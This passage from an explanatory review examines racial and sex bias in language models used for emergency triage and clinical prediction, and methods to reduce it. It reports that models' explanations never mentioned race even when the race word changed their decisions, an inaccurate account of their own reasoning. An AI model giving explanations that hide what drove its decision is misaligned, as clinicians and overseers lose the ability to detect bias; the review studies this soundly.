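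The last column raises a problem with the largest gaps. Triage levels are whole numbers, so an average over 190 patients must be a whole number divided by 190. The averages for Llama, Gemini and o3-mini meet this condition, but those for the other four models fit 65, 44, 60 and 42 patients instead, and the paper doesn't explain why. These models may have rated fewer patients, or the averages may leave out patients whose level was the same in every version. In the second case, the gaps would be in the right direction but exaggerated. For example, the gap of 0.46 for men in GPT-4o mini would be 0.16 across all 190 patients.

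Lee and colleagues also overstate two results. They write that white men were consistently the least preferred group in all models, but their table shows this in only three of the seven, including one tie. They also write that every model had at least one significant bias, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini had none for sex, race or the combination. These two null results show that a model can rate real emergency cases with no detectable effect of the race word.

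o3-mini may have produced this result because it reasons step by step before answering. When the researchers asked four of the other models to do the same, the race effect was no longer significant in either Claude model but remained in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.0 Flash isn't a reasoning model.

Lee and colleagues found the direction puzzling because it runs counter to the usual disparities in health care. They suggest that the last stage of training, in which developers reward safe and acceptable answers, may have caused it by unintentionally favouring some groups. BERT-type models have no such stage. If the explanation is right, a generative model could have learned one racial pattern from its pretraining text and the opposite one from its later training. Researchers could test this by having an open model rate the same cases before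 and after the last stage. Lee and colleagues couldn't do this with the commercial models because their developers don't release the earlier versions.

### Teams of models

Developers increasingly have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether this discussion removes the effect of a race word. They wrote short descriptions of 120 MIMIC-IV-ED patients and changed only the first phrase, inserting a race word so that "47-year-old male" became "47-year-old Black male".

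Each team had five copies of the same model. The copies first rated the patient separately, then revised their answers over two rounds after receiving answers from other copies. A final step combined the five answers into one decision. Depending on which of four designs the team used, each copy received answers from all the others, from two neighbours, from the previous copy in a chain, or from a central copy that collected answers from the rest.

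The table compares the copies' first answers with the team decisions. The first three columns of numbers cover 1,440 pairs of answers for each model. The last column gives the range of average gaps across the four designs. A positive gap means the Black version was more urgent.

| Model | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Same level | Team gap, in triage levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
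| Qwen3 | 80 | 25 | 1,335 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| Mistral | 127 | 26 | 1,287 | 0.019 to 0.069 |
| MedGemma | 93 | 24 | 1,323 | 0.039 to 0.058 |
| Phi-4 | 63 | 26 | 1,351 | 0.025 to 0.042 |
| Llama | 99 | 11 | 1,330 | 0.039 to 0.061 |

Changing the race word changed the first answer in 6.2% to 10.6% of pairs, depending on the model. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because the researchers used a setting that makes answers vary at random. Random changes should go in both directions about equally, so the excess in one direction is a better measure of the effect. This excess was 101 pairs (7.0%) for Mistral and 37 pairs (2.6%) for Phi-4.

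The team decisions were also more urgent on average for the Black version in 57 of 60 runs, with no difference in the other three. The runs covered five models and four designs, with three runs of each combination. The largest average gap came from Mistral when every copy received all the others' answers. In 360 pairs of decisions, the Black version was more urgent in 35 and the white version in 10, an average gap of 0.069 levels ((35 − 10) / 360).

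The results are impressively consistent, but the 60 experiments are not independent. They all used the same 120 patients, so any peculiarity of those cases could affect every result. The firmer finding is that five models from different developers all leaned in the same direction.

The models also rated the Hispanic version more urgent than the white one in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and design, and the Asian version in 18. This suggests that the word "white" may lower the urgency rating at least as much as "Black" raises it. A comparison with descriptions that contain no race word would distinguish the two effects.

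Wang and colleagues also conclude that every model has a team design that amplifies its bias, but the evidence for this is weaker. They count a design as amplifying bias if the final gap is at least as large as the gap in the first answers. If discussion had no effect, about half of the designs would meet this standard by chance, and 13 of the 20 did. With four designs per model, most models would have at least one by chance. The study does give good evidence that discussion doesn't remove the gap, which makes sense because averaging cancels random errors but not a tendency that all the copies share.

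The models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers asked teams of Qwen3 and Mistral copies to explain their answers, the decision changed with the race word in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race. Removing the race word from the final step changed the gap by at most about 0.02 levels, because the difference was already present in the copies' triage numbers.

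Small studies can easily miss effects of this size. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* used 45 patient descriptions, with "White" or "Black" added. Lee and colleagues cite a 45-case study in which demographic information did not affect performance, but they consider it too small to generalise from. If the race word changes 6% to 11% of answers, only three to five answers would change in 45 cases. Marking each answer as correct or incorrect would hide some of those changes, because a model could move from one wrong triage level to another.

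### Stigmatizing details in the record

Jarrett and colleagues (2026), in *npj Digital Medicine*, judged models' triage choices by what later happened to real patients. They paired emergency patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, and asked three openly available models which patient was more likely to deteriorate and should have priority. The records came from Stanford Medicine and the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC's data. UT Southwestern, which led the study, reported in its announcement, *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), that the models chose the higher-risk patient much more often than chance before the researchers added any demographic or social details.

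The team then added one of 18 kinds of detail to the record of the patient who would get worse. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports the main figures from 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department moved the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and it did some harm with every model at both hospitals. Adding a history of psychiatric emergencies moved the choice away in up to 9.5% of comparisons. The results varied considerably between models.

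Race, language and insurance caused no consistent harmful shifts. This is the most important null result about race because the test was large and used patients' outcomes instead of another person's triage decision. It doesn't contradict the findings of Wang and colleagues, because adding a race word that raised the urgency assigned to the patient who later deteriorated would not count as harmful.

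Stigmatizing wording caused harmful changes 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more often than neutral wording, but the examples are not exact equivalents. UT Southwestern gives "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" as a neutral description and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" as a stigmatizing one. The second patient has a higher risk of overdose and infection, so some of the effect could come from medical information rather than tone.

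Even if the race word itself does no harm, a model could disadvantage Black patients through such details. In some other hospital records, notes about Black patients were more likely to contain stigmatising language. If nurses also describe Black patients as frequent visitors more often than white patients with the same number of visits, a model that gives frequent visitors lower priority will put Black patients further back in the queue more often.

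### When the demographic word is medically relevant

A demographic word can change a model's recommendation because it gives the model information about the likely diagnosis. The clearest example concerns sex. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested three newer models on the same symptoms of persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances. Only the patient's stated age and sex changed, and each model answered each version 30 times.

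| Model | Young women sent to emergency care | Young men sent to emergency care |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The models tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that mostly affects women of childbearing age. For men, they more often considered a tumour or another mass in the skull. The difference in emergency referrals disappeared at age 65.

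It was reasonable for the models to rate this illness as more likely in young women. But they should not have based urgency on the likely diagnosis alone, since a young woman with these symptoms could also have a tumour. The models rated the symptoms as about equally severe for both sexes, which makes the lower urgency even harder to justify. The test used only one set of symptoms, so it can't show how common this mistake is.

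The word "Black" can legitimately raise the probability of sickle-cell disease. A patient with severe pain and known sickle-cell disease needs prompt treatment whatever their race. If the record doesn't mention the disease, the race word might lead a model to suggest it sooner, which would help some patients. But the same association could lead a model to miss other causes of pain in a Black patient, or sickle-cell disease in a white one.

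Race is not useful for diagnosing a broken ankle or deciding whether it needs treatment, so a change in the recommended painkiller when only the race word changes would be hard to defend. To separate legitimate from unjustified effects, researchers could have clinicians mark, before the test, the cases where race might be medically relevant, then compare the effect of the race word in marked and unmarked cases. Lee and colleagues instead assumed that race and sex should never change the triage level, because the official guidelines for the index have no separate rules for demographic groups. They acknowledge this is a simplification, particularly for sex.

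### Why the direction changes between studies

GPT-3.5 predicted higher costs and longer stays for white patients, while later models rated Black patients as more urgent. These results need not conflict, because the researchers asked different questions. A predicted cost may reflect what the model has learned about hospitals' usual spending on different groups. Triage questions are about what should happen to one patient, and the training in acceptable behaviour that Lee and colleagues suspect may affect those answers more.

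The studies also used different models and cases, so the question may not explain why their results differ. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese language models and found that biases varied with both the task and the model. One of them, Qwen, recommended transfers more often for uninsured patients and suggested that women needed less pain medication. The pretraining text can also matter, as it did for pain medication in the small models of Maslenkova and colleagues. To isolate the effect of the question, researchers would have to ask one model about triage, cost and pain relief for the same patients.

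### When more care is a harm

A higher cost or a longer stay could mean more thorough treatment, or it could mean unnecessary tests and days in bed. A model that predicted more intensive care for Black patients near the end of life could be repeating the longer ventilation in the Boston records. Too little medication for severe pain is clearly a failure, although too strong an opioid can also cause injury or addiction.

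Triage is different because moving one patient ahead makes another wait for the same doctors and beds. Wang and colleagues argue that overstating one group's urgency helps neither group, since it uses up limited capacity and exposes that group to unnecessary tests and admissions, while the other group waits longer. They object mainly that care comes to depend on who patients are instead of what they need.

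Doctors and nurses have often undertreated Black patients, so a model that gives Black patients higher priority might correct an existing bias. It would do so only if it raised the urgency of the patients whom staff had underrated, and by about the right amount. Moving a Black patient with a sprained wrist ahead of others would not help a Black patient whose chest pain a nurse had dismissed. None of the studies shows that a model raises urgency for the right patients by the right amount.

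Whether a change in triage level does harm depends on the patient's actual need. Suppose a model gives level 2 to the Black version of a patient and level 3, which is less urgent, to the white version. If the correct level is 2, the mistake is the white patient's low priority, even though the comparison looks like favouritism towards Black patients. If the correct level is 3, the Black patient would take a place that someone else needed more.

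Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o's triage level was less urgent than the nurse's for 31.8% of 1,000 other MIMIC-IV-ED patients and more urgent for 11.4%. When a model underrates the urgency of so many patients, raising it for some will often bring them closer to the nurse's level. Wang and colleagues found signs of this in four of their five models, where the average error was slightly smaller for the Black version. But all five models overrated urgency, relative to the nurse's level, more often for the Black version than for the white version.

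These errors were much larger than the effect of race. A single copy's answer differed from the recorded triage level by 0.71 to 1.04 levels on average, depending on the model. The largest average gap between the Black and white versions of a team decision was 0.069 levels. For most individual patients, the model's general inaccuracy would therefore be more dangerous than the racial gap. The gap still matters because it affects the same groups every time, whereas many other errors would partly cancel out across a hospital.

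The recorded levels are triage nurses' judgements, so they can distort a comparison between groups just as billing codes can. Using later deterioration as the standard, as Jarrett and colleagues did, only partly avoids relying on the nurse's decision, since a long wait may cause a patient to deteriorate and quick action by staff may prevent it. If waiting times differ by race, the outcomes will partly reflect that difference.

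## Attempts to remove the bias

Researchers have tried to reduce bias in the training records, during further pretraining, inside the finished model and in its final decisions. Each method acts at only one stage, so it can miss bias from another. Several methods improve a bias score, but the evidence that they close gaps between racial groups on medical tasks is weak.

### Training the model against a second network

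Zhang and colleagues tried to remove group information while the model was learning from the MIMIC-III notes. They used adversarial training, which adds a small second network, called a discriminator. It learns to predict the patient's group, such as gender, from the language model's numerical summary of a passage. At each step, the training software does the following:

1. The language model turns a passage into a summary, *h*.
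2. The discriminator predicts the patient's group, *z*, from *h* and receives a penalty for a poor prediction.
3. The software adjusts the discriminator to lower that penalty.
4. It reverses the sign of the adjustment for the language model, which makes *h* less useful for predicting the group.
5. The language model also continues its ordinary exercises, so it can't succeed by discarding all information.

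BERT processes passages in pairs, so there are two discriminators, a₁ and a₂. The total loss, added up over all pairs, is

L = L_adv(a₁(J(h)), z₁) + L_adv(a₂(J(h)), z₂) + L_LM + L_NS

The first two terms are the discriminators' penalties. L_LM and L_NS are the penalties for BERT's ordinary hidden-word and next-passage tasks. J passes *h* to the discriminators unchanged, but multiplies the adjustment sent back to the language model by −λ. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the group. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 1.

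For gender, the number of tasks with a significant recall gap fell from 13 to 9 out of 57. Parity gaps stayed at 25 and specificity gaps at 20, although the share of specificity gaps favouring men fell from 80% to 70%. The counts come from one version of each model and vary between training runs, so the fall from 13 to 9 could be partly or wholly due to chance.

The "debiased" representations also still encoded gender, which a new classifier could predict from them with an AUC of 0.87, down from 0.92. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may have been too weak for a model as large as BERT, and that training one of similar size would be impractical. Another possible reason is that the discriminators received only the summary from BERT's last layer, while the prediction tasks used the last four layers, so nothing directly penalised gender information in the other three.

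The method also acts on the summary, not on the numbers for individual words. BERT uses those numbers to fill in blanks, so even successful adversarial training might not change an answer such as "prison". Zhang and colleagues make the same point about other tasks that rely on individual words, such as finding names in a text.

Accuracy changed little overall. The correlation between the two models' precision–recall scores across the 57 tasks was 0.996, but a correlation this high mostly shows that the tasks kept their relative difficulty. The score for predicting disorders of the heart's electrical conduction from all notes fell by almost a third, from 0.39 to 0.27.

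### What adversarial training did to the racial gaps

The appendix reports a separate attempt to remove ethnicity, but the table contains errors. The column headings appear to be swapped, because the columns headed "With FDR Correction" match the main, uncorrected results and those headed "Without FDR Correction" match the corrected ones. Nearly all the uncorrected specificity figures are also copies of the recall figures, which makes them unusable.

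The numbers of tasks with a significant recall gap, under corrected headings, are as follows. Each percentage is the share of those gaps that favour the named group.

| Group | Baseline, uncorrected | Debiased, uncorrected | Baseline, corrected | Debiased, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4 (75%) | 6 (100%) | 0 | 1 (100%) |
| Black | 5 (20%) | 7 (71%) | 2 (0%) | 4 (50%) |
| Hispanic | 7 (0%) | 6 (0%) | 7 (0%) | 6 (0%) |
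| Asian | 8 (62%) | 7 (29%) | 6 (50%) | 7 (29%) |
| "Other" race | 10 (0%) | 11 (9%) | 10 (0%) | 10 (0%) |

Before correction, the baseline model had five gaps for Black patients, four against them and one in their favour. The debiased model had more gaps, seven in total, but only two were against Black patients and five were in their favour. After correction, each model had two gaps against Black patients.

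Asian patients had the opposite result, with the number of gaps against them rising from three to five before correction. Hispanic patients had lower recall in every significant task, with or without adversarial training. Adversarial training seems to have shifted the gaps between groups more than it removed them, though differences of two or three tasks are too small to interpret with confidence. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether a new classifier could still predict race from the debiased model.

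### Why hiding the group can be the wrong aim

If a model's representation contained no information about a patient's group, predictions based only on it would flag every group at the same rate. Zhang and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own method, because equal flagging rates can be wrong when illness rates differ between groups.

Suppose an illness affects 200 of 1,000 patients in one group and 100 of 1,000 in another. A perfect system would flag exactly those patients. If it had to flag 150 in each group, it would miss at least 50 cases in the first and raise at least 50 false alarms in the second. Hiding the group would then create a recall gap that the perfect system did not have.

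Zhang and colleagues suggest applying adversarial training during task training instead, when diagnosis labels are available. A discriminator could then compare only patients with the same diagnosis. The model would be trained to hide differences between Black and white patients with heart failure, for example, but could still use the fact that heart failure is more common in one group. This could lead to equal recall and specificity across groups instead of equal flagging rates. The method would still depend on the labels, so it couldn't correct for billing codes that miss more cases in one group.

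### Changing the decisions afterwards

Post-processing changes how a model's scores become decisions, without changing the model. Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2020), a different team from the one behind *Cross-Care*, tried this on MIMIC-III in *Exploring Text Specific and Blackbox Fairness Algorithms in Multimodal Clinical NLP*. They predicted death in hospital and 25 conditions with one network for the notes, another for charted measurements such as blood pressure, and a combination of the two. None of these was a BERT model.

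One method aims for equalized odds, meaning equal recall and specificity in every group. It sets separate cutoffs for each group and, where necessary, makes some decisions at random. Suppose that at a false-alarm rate of 10%, a model finds 80% of cases in white patients but only 70% in Black patients. Moving a cutoff can't improve how well the model ranks Black patients. If no pair of cutoffs gives both groups the same rates, the method has to randomize some decisions about white patients, which makes those decisions less accurate.

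Post-processing generally reduced the differences in recall and specificity between groups, but it also lowered the AUC. Both effects were weaker when the method used the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions. A hospital may reasonably refuse to worsen care for one group without improving it for another. The hospital would also need each patient's race when making the prediction, so post-processing is incompatible with removing race from the inputs.

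Small groups are a problem here too. The test set for death in hospital has only 60 Asian patients, so equalising recall in this sample may not equalise it for future patients.

### Removing race from word representations

Chen and colleagues also tried to remove race from the word representations themselves. They used BioWordVec's fixed lists of numbers, or vectors. From sets of words related to race, they calculated the directions in which the vectors differed by race. They then subtracted the part of each word's vector that lay along those directions:

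w′ = (w − w_B) / ‖w − w_B‖

Here w is the original vector, w_B is the part to remove, and the division restores the vector's length to 1. For example, if w is (0.6, 0.8) and the first number represents race, then w_B is (0.6, 0). Subtracting w_B leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling.

This also tended to narrow the gaps in recall and specificity, but less than post-processing did. For one condition, it both narrowed the racial gaps and improved the AUC, though Chen and colleagues stress that this didn't happen consistently. Adding the charted measurements to the notes improved accuracy but left the largest racial gap in recall for that condition about the same.

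A simpler approach is to change the training notes. In swapped-gender augmentation, a developer adds a copy of each note with the same label but with the gender words swapped, so that "he" becomes "she" and "man" becomes "woman". This weakens the correlation between gender words and labels in the training data. Sogancioglu and Kaya found that swapping pronouns changed some predictions of depression, and reported that this augmentation significantly reduced the effect.

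The same method would probably be much less effective against racial bias. Few discharge summaries state the patient's race, so most of the copies would be identical to the originals. Swapping "Black" and "white" would also leave indirect clues such as "reddened" in place.

### Removing stereotypes about disease

Subtracting a direction also works, with some changes, on BERT-type models. Xie, Hassanpour and Vosoughi (2024), in *Addressing Healthcare-related Racial and LGBTQ+ Biases in Pretrained Language Models*, tested it on 15 models, none trained on MIMIC-III notes. They first measured how often each model preferred a sentence linking Black patients with a stereotypical disease, such as hypertension or sickle-cell anaemia, over one linking them with another disease, such as leukaemia. A score of 50% is neutral, as in StereoSet.

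All 15 models scored above 50% for race, with an average of 74.3%. BERT scored 69.1%, while PubMedBERT, which is the same size, scored 82.3%. This agrees with the other evidence that training on biomedical papers strengthens associations between race and disease. Like other association scores, this one doesn't distinguish stereotypes from facts. It also doesn't correct for how common the disease names are, so a model might rate "hypertension" as more likely than "scoliosis" for any patient.

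The team compared three ways of reducing the bias:

- Dropout repeats some training on Wikipedia text while randomly switching off parts of the network, so that the model relies less on any one association.
- SentenceDebias finds the main directions in which sentences about different groups differ, then subtracts them.
- Iterative nullspace projection trains a simple classifier to recognise stereotyped sentences, removes the direction it uses, and repeats the process.

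SentenceDebias worked best, improving 51 of 60 results (15 models, each given two tests for racial bias and two for LGBTQ+ bias), but the changes were modest. On the sentence test for race, scores started an average of 24 percentage points from neutral and moved by about 7 points. PubMedBERT's score moved by 9.9 points, which would still leave it above 72%. The researchers used the same kinds of sentences and disease lists both to find the bias directions that SentenceDebias removes and to test the models, so some improvement was likely.

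Debiasing hardly affected performance on other tasks. After SentenceDebias, PubMedBERT's accuracy in answering questions about biomedical abstracts fell from 55.8% to 54.3%, and its score for recognising drugs and diseases barely changed. Xie and colleagues conclude that the methods reduce bias without compromising performance, but they didn't test whether debiasing makes predictions about patients more equal. Steed and colleagues removed a gender direction from RoBERTa before training it on specific tasks, and found that this barely changed the gender gaps in the trained model.

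### Finding gender and race inside generative models

If a method could find the exact part of a model that represents race, a developer might be able to switch it off without damaging the rest. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, looked for such parts in OLMo-7B, an openly available generative model, using activation patching:

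1. Give the model a text about a woman and save its internal numbers.
2. Give it a similar text about a man.
3. During the second run, replace the numbers at one layer with those saved from the first.
4. Check whether the model now treats the patient as a woman.

Patching replaces the numbers at one layer of a model. If this is enough to change the patient's gender in the model's output, that layer carries information about gender. Ahsan and colleagues found this information concentrated in the middle layers, where patching could reliably change the gender. Patching there also changed the patients the model described for particular illnesses and its predictions of depression risk. Information about race was spread across early and middle layers, and patching changed race less reliably.

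This is probably because a few common words signal gender, while the clues to race are more varied and have other meanings. A model has to represent "Haiti" as a place and sickle-cell anaemia as a disease, so it can't store everything related to race in one spot.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found evidence for this in three other models. They used sentences from MIMIC-III notes in *C-REACT*, separating those that state a patient's race from those that only mention a language or country. They found partly different sets of neurons (the smallest units of the network) with each kind of sentence. For Black patients, direct mentions of race led to neurons associated with words like "African", and indirect mentions led to neurons associated with places such as the Caribbean. One neuron in Qwen was associated with "racist", "Harlem" and "segregation".

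Hu and colleagues then had the models guess a patient's race from the indirect sentences. Llama labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian, perhaps because many of the white patients' sentences mentioned Russian. Reversing and amplifying the neurons linked to explicit words for Asian people corrected about 80% of these mistakes. The same method corrected all 27 of Qwen's.

These success rates are less impressive than they look, because the models had three options and the intervention suppressed the wrong one. It might also have stopped the models from recognising patients who were Asian, but this wouldn't appear in the published correction rates, which cover only patients the models had misclassified. With a stronger intervention, 63% of Qwen's answers no longer named any of the three groups. The experiment tested only guesses about race, so it can't show whether changing these neurons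 would make diagnoses or treatment fairer.

### Turning a race feature up and down

Ahsan and Wallace found their race-related features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of about 16,000 features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature ideally stands for one recognisable idea. The public labels for these features were based on general text and were often wrong for hospital notes. For example, a feature labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs responded to heart-valve replacements. The researchers therefore relabelled the features using clinical text.

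Researchers first increased the activation of the feature most closely linked to Black patients in two sizes of Gemma 2, then asked the models to judge from 500 hospital summaries whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Increasing the activation of features linked to white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one. None of the models' explanations mentioned race.

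This is the closest parallel in a generative model to the SciBERT example of the belligerent patient, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a race word. The feature also responds to ideas such as incarceration, so turning it up may have added those too. The researchers also chose the strength of the intervention partly by how many "yes" answers it produced, so the figures are closer to the largest possible effect than to a typical one.

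Turning the feature off worked well when the models generated fictional patients. In the smaller model's stories about cocaine abuse, the share of Black patients fell from 88% to 46% with the feature off, but only to 64% with an instruction to avoid stereotypes. In the larger model's stories about uterine fibroids, the share fell from 99% to 73% with the feature off and to 84% with the instruction.

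The results were much weaker when the models answered questions about a specific patient. Ahsan and Wallace added "African-American" or "white" to the same case and compared how strongly each model preferred "yes" to "no". They then turned off all the features they had linked to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The third column gives the difference between the Black and white versions on a log scale, and the fourth converts it to an odds ratio.

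| Question | Model | Difference | Odds of "yes", Black relative to white | Reduction with race features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of cocaine abuse | Smaller | 0.15 | 1.16 | None |
| Risk of gestational hypertension | Smaller | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| Give pain medication | Smaller | 0.17 | 1.19 | None |
| Risk of uterine fibroids | Larger | 0.51 | 1.67 | 0.05 |
| Give pain medication | Larger | −0.20 | 0.82 | None |

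All five differences were statistically significant before the intervention. For pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients, although every patient in that test should have received the medication. Turning off the race features removed at most about a sixth of any difference, and turning off race features in five layers at once didn't help either.

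A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tests. For cocaine abuse, it overcorrected and made the model more likely to answer "yes" for white patients. Instructions are easy to add and test, but baseline clinical BERT can't follow them.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a model's representation of race may be fairly localised in simple tasks but mixed with medical concepts in realistic ones. When a model generates a fictional patient, it has to assign a race, and a single feature can strongly affect which one. A judgement about fibroids draws on many features, some of which may be labelled as medical but also carry racial information. Turning off those features too could remove the information needed for the diagnosis.

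### Adding records from other patients

A common recommendation is to collect more data from underrepresented groups. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this with structured intensive-care records, such as laboratory results, instead of notes. They trained models on 1,000 records from one of 12 US hospitals, added 1,000 records from another, and measured the change in accuracy for each racial group.

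Adding data from the best choice of hospital raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points on average. The median choice raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Choosing a hospital with a higher share of Black patients didn't reliably help them, and neither did adding only Black patients' records. Jones and colleagues similarly found that a group's share of the training data didn't predict recall for that group.

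A better guide was whether the added records brought the model's rate of positive predictions for a group closer to the group's true rate. If 10% of Black patients in a hospital die and the model predicts death for 20%, at least a tenth of its predictions for them must be wrong. Data that correct this mismatch can help, but a hospital needs reliable outcomes for its own patients to identify such data.

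Tan and colleagues also tried calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities so that, for example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. They conclude that combining calibration with added data generally works best and improves the worst results. Their table shows that improvement in the worst results only for white patients. For Black patients, calibration changed the worst result from a loss of 4.1 points to a loss of 5.9, and the best from a gain of 4.2 to a gain of 3.4, although the margins of error overlap.

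A second test used MIMIC-IV records to predict death in hospital, treating emergency, elective and urgent admissions as separate sources. Adding emergency records to the urgent ones raised accuracy for white patients by 1.6 percentage points and lowered it for Black patients by 4.2. But the urgent group included only 17 Black patients, so each one accounts for about 6 points of their accuracy.
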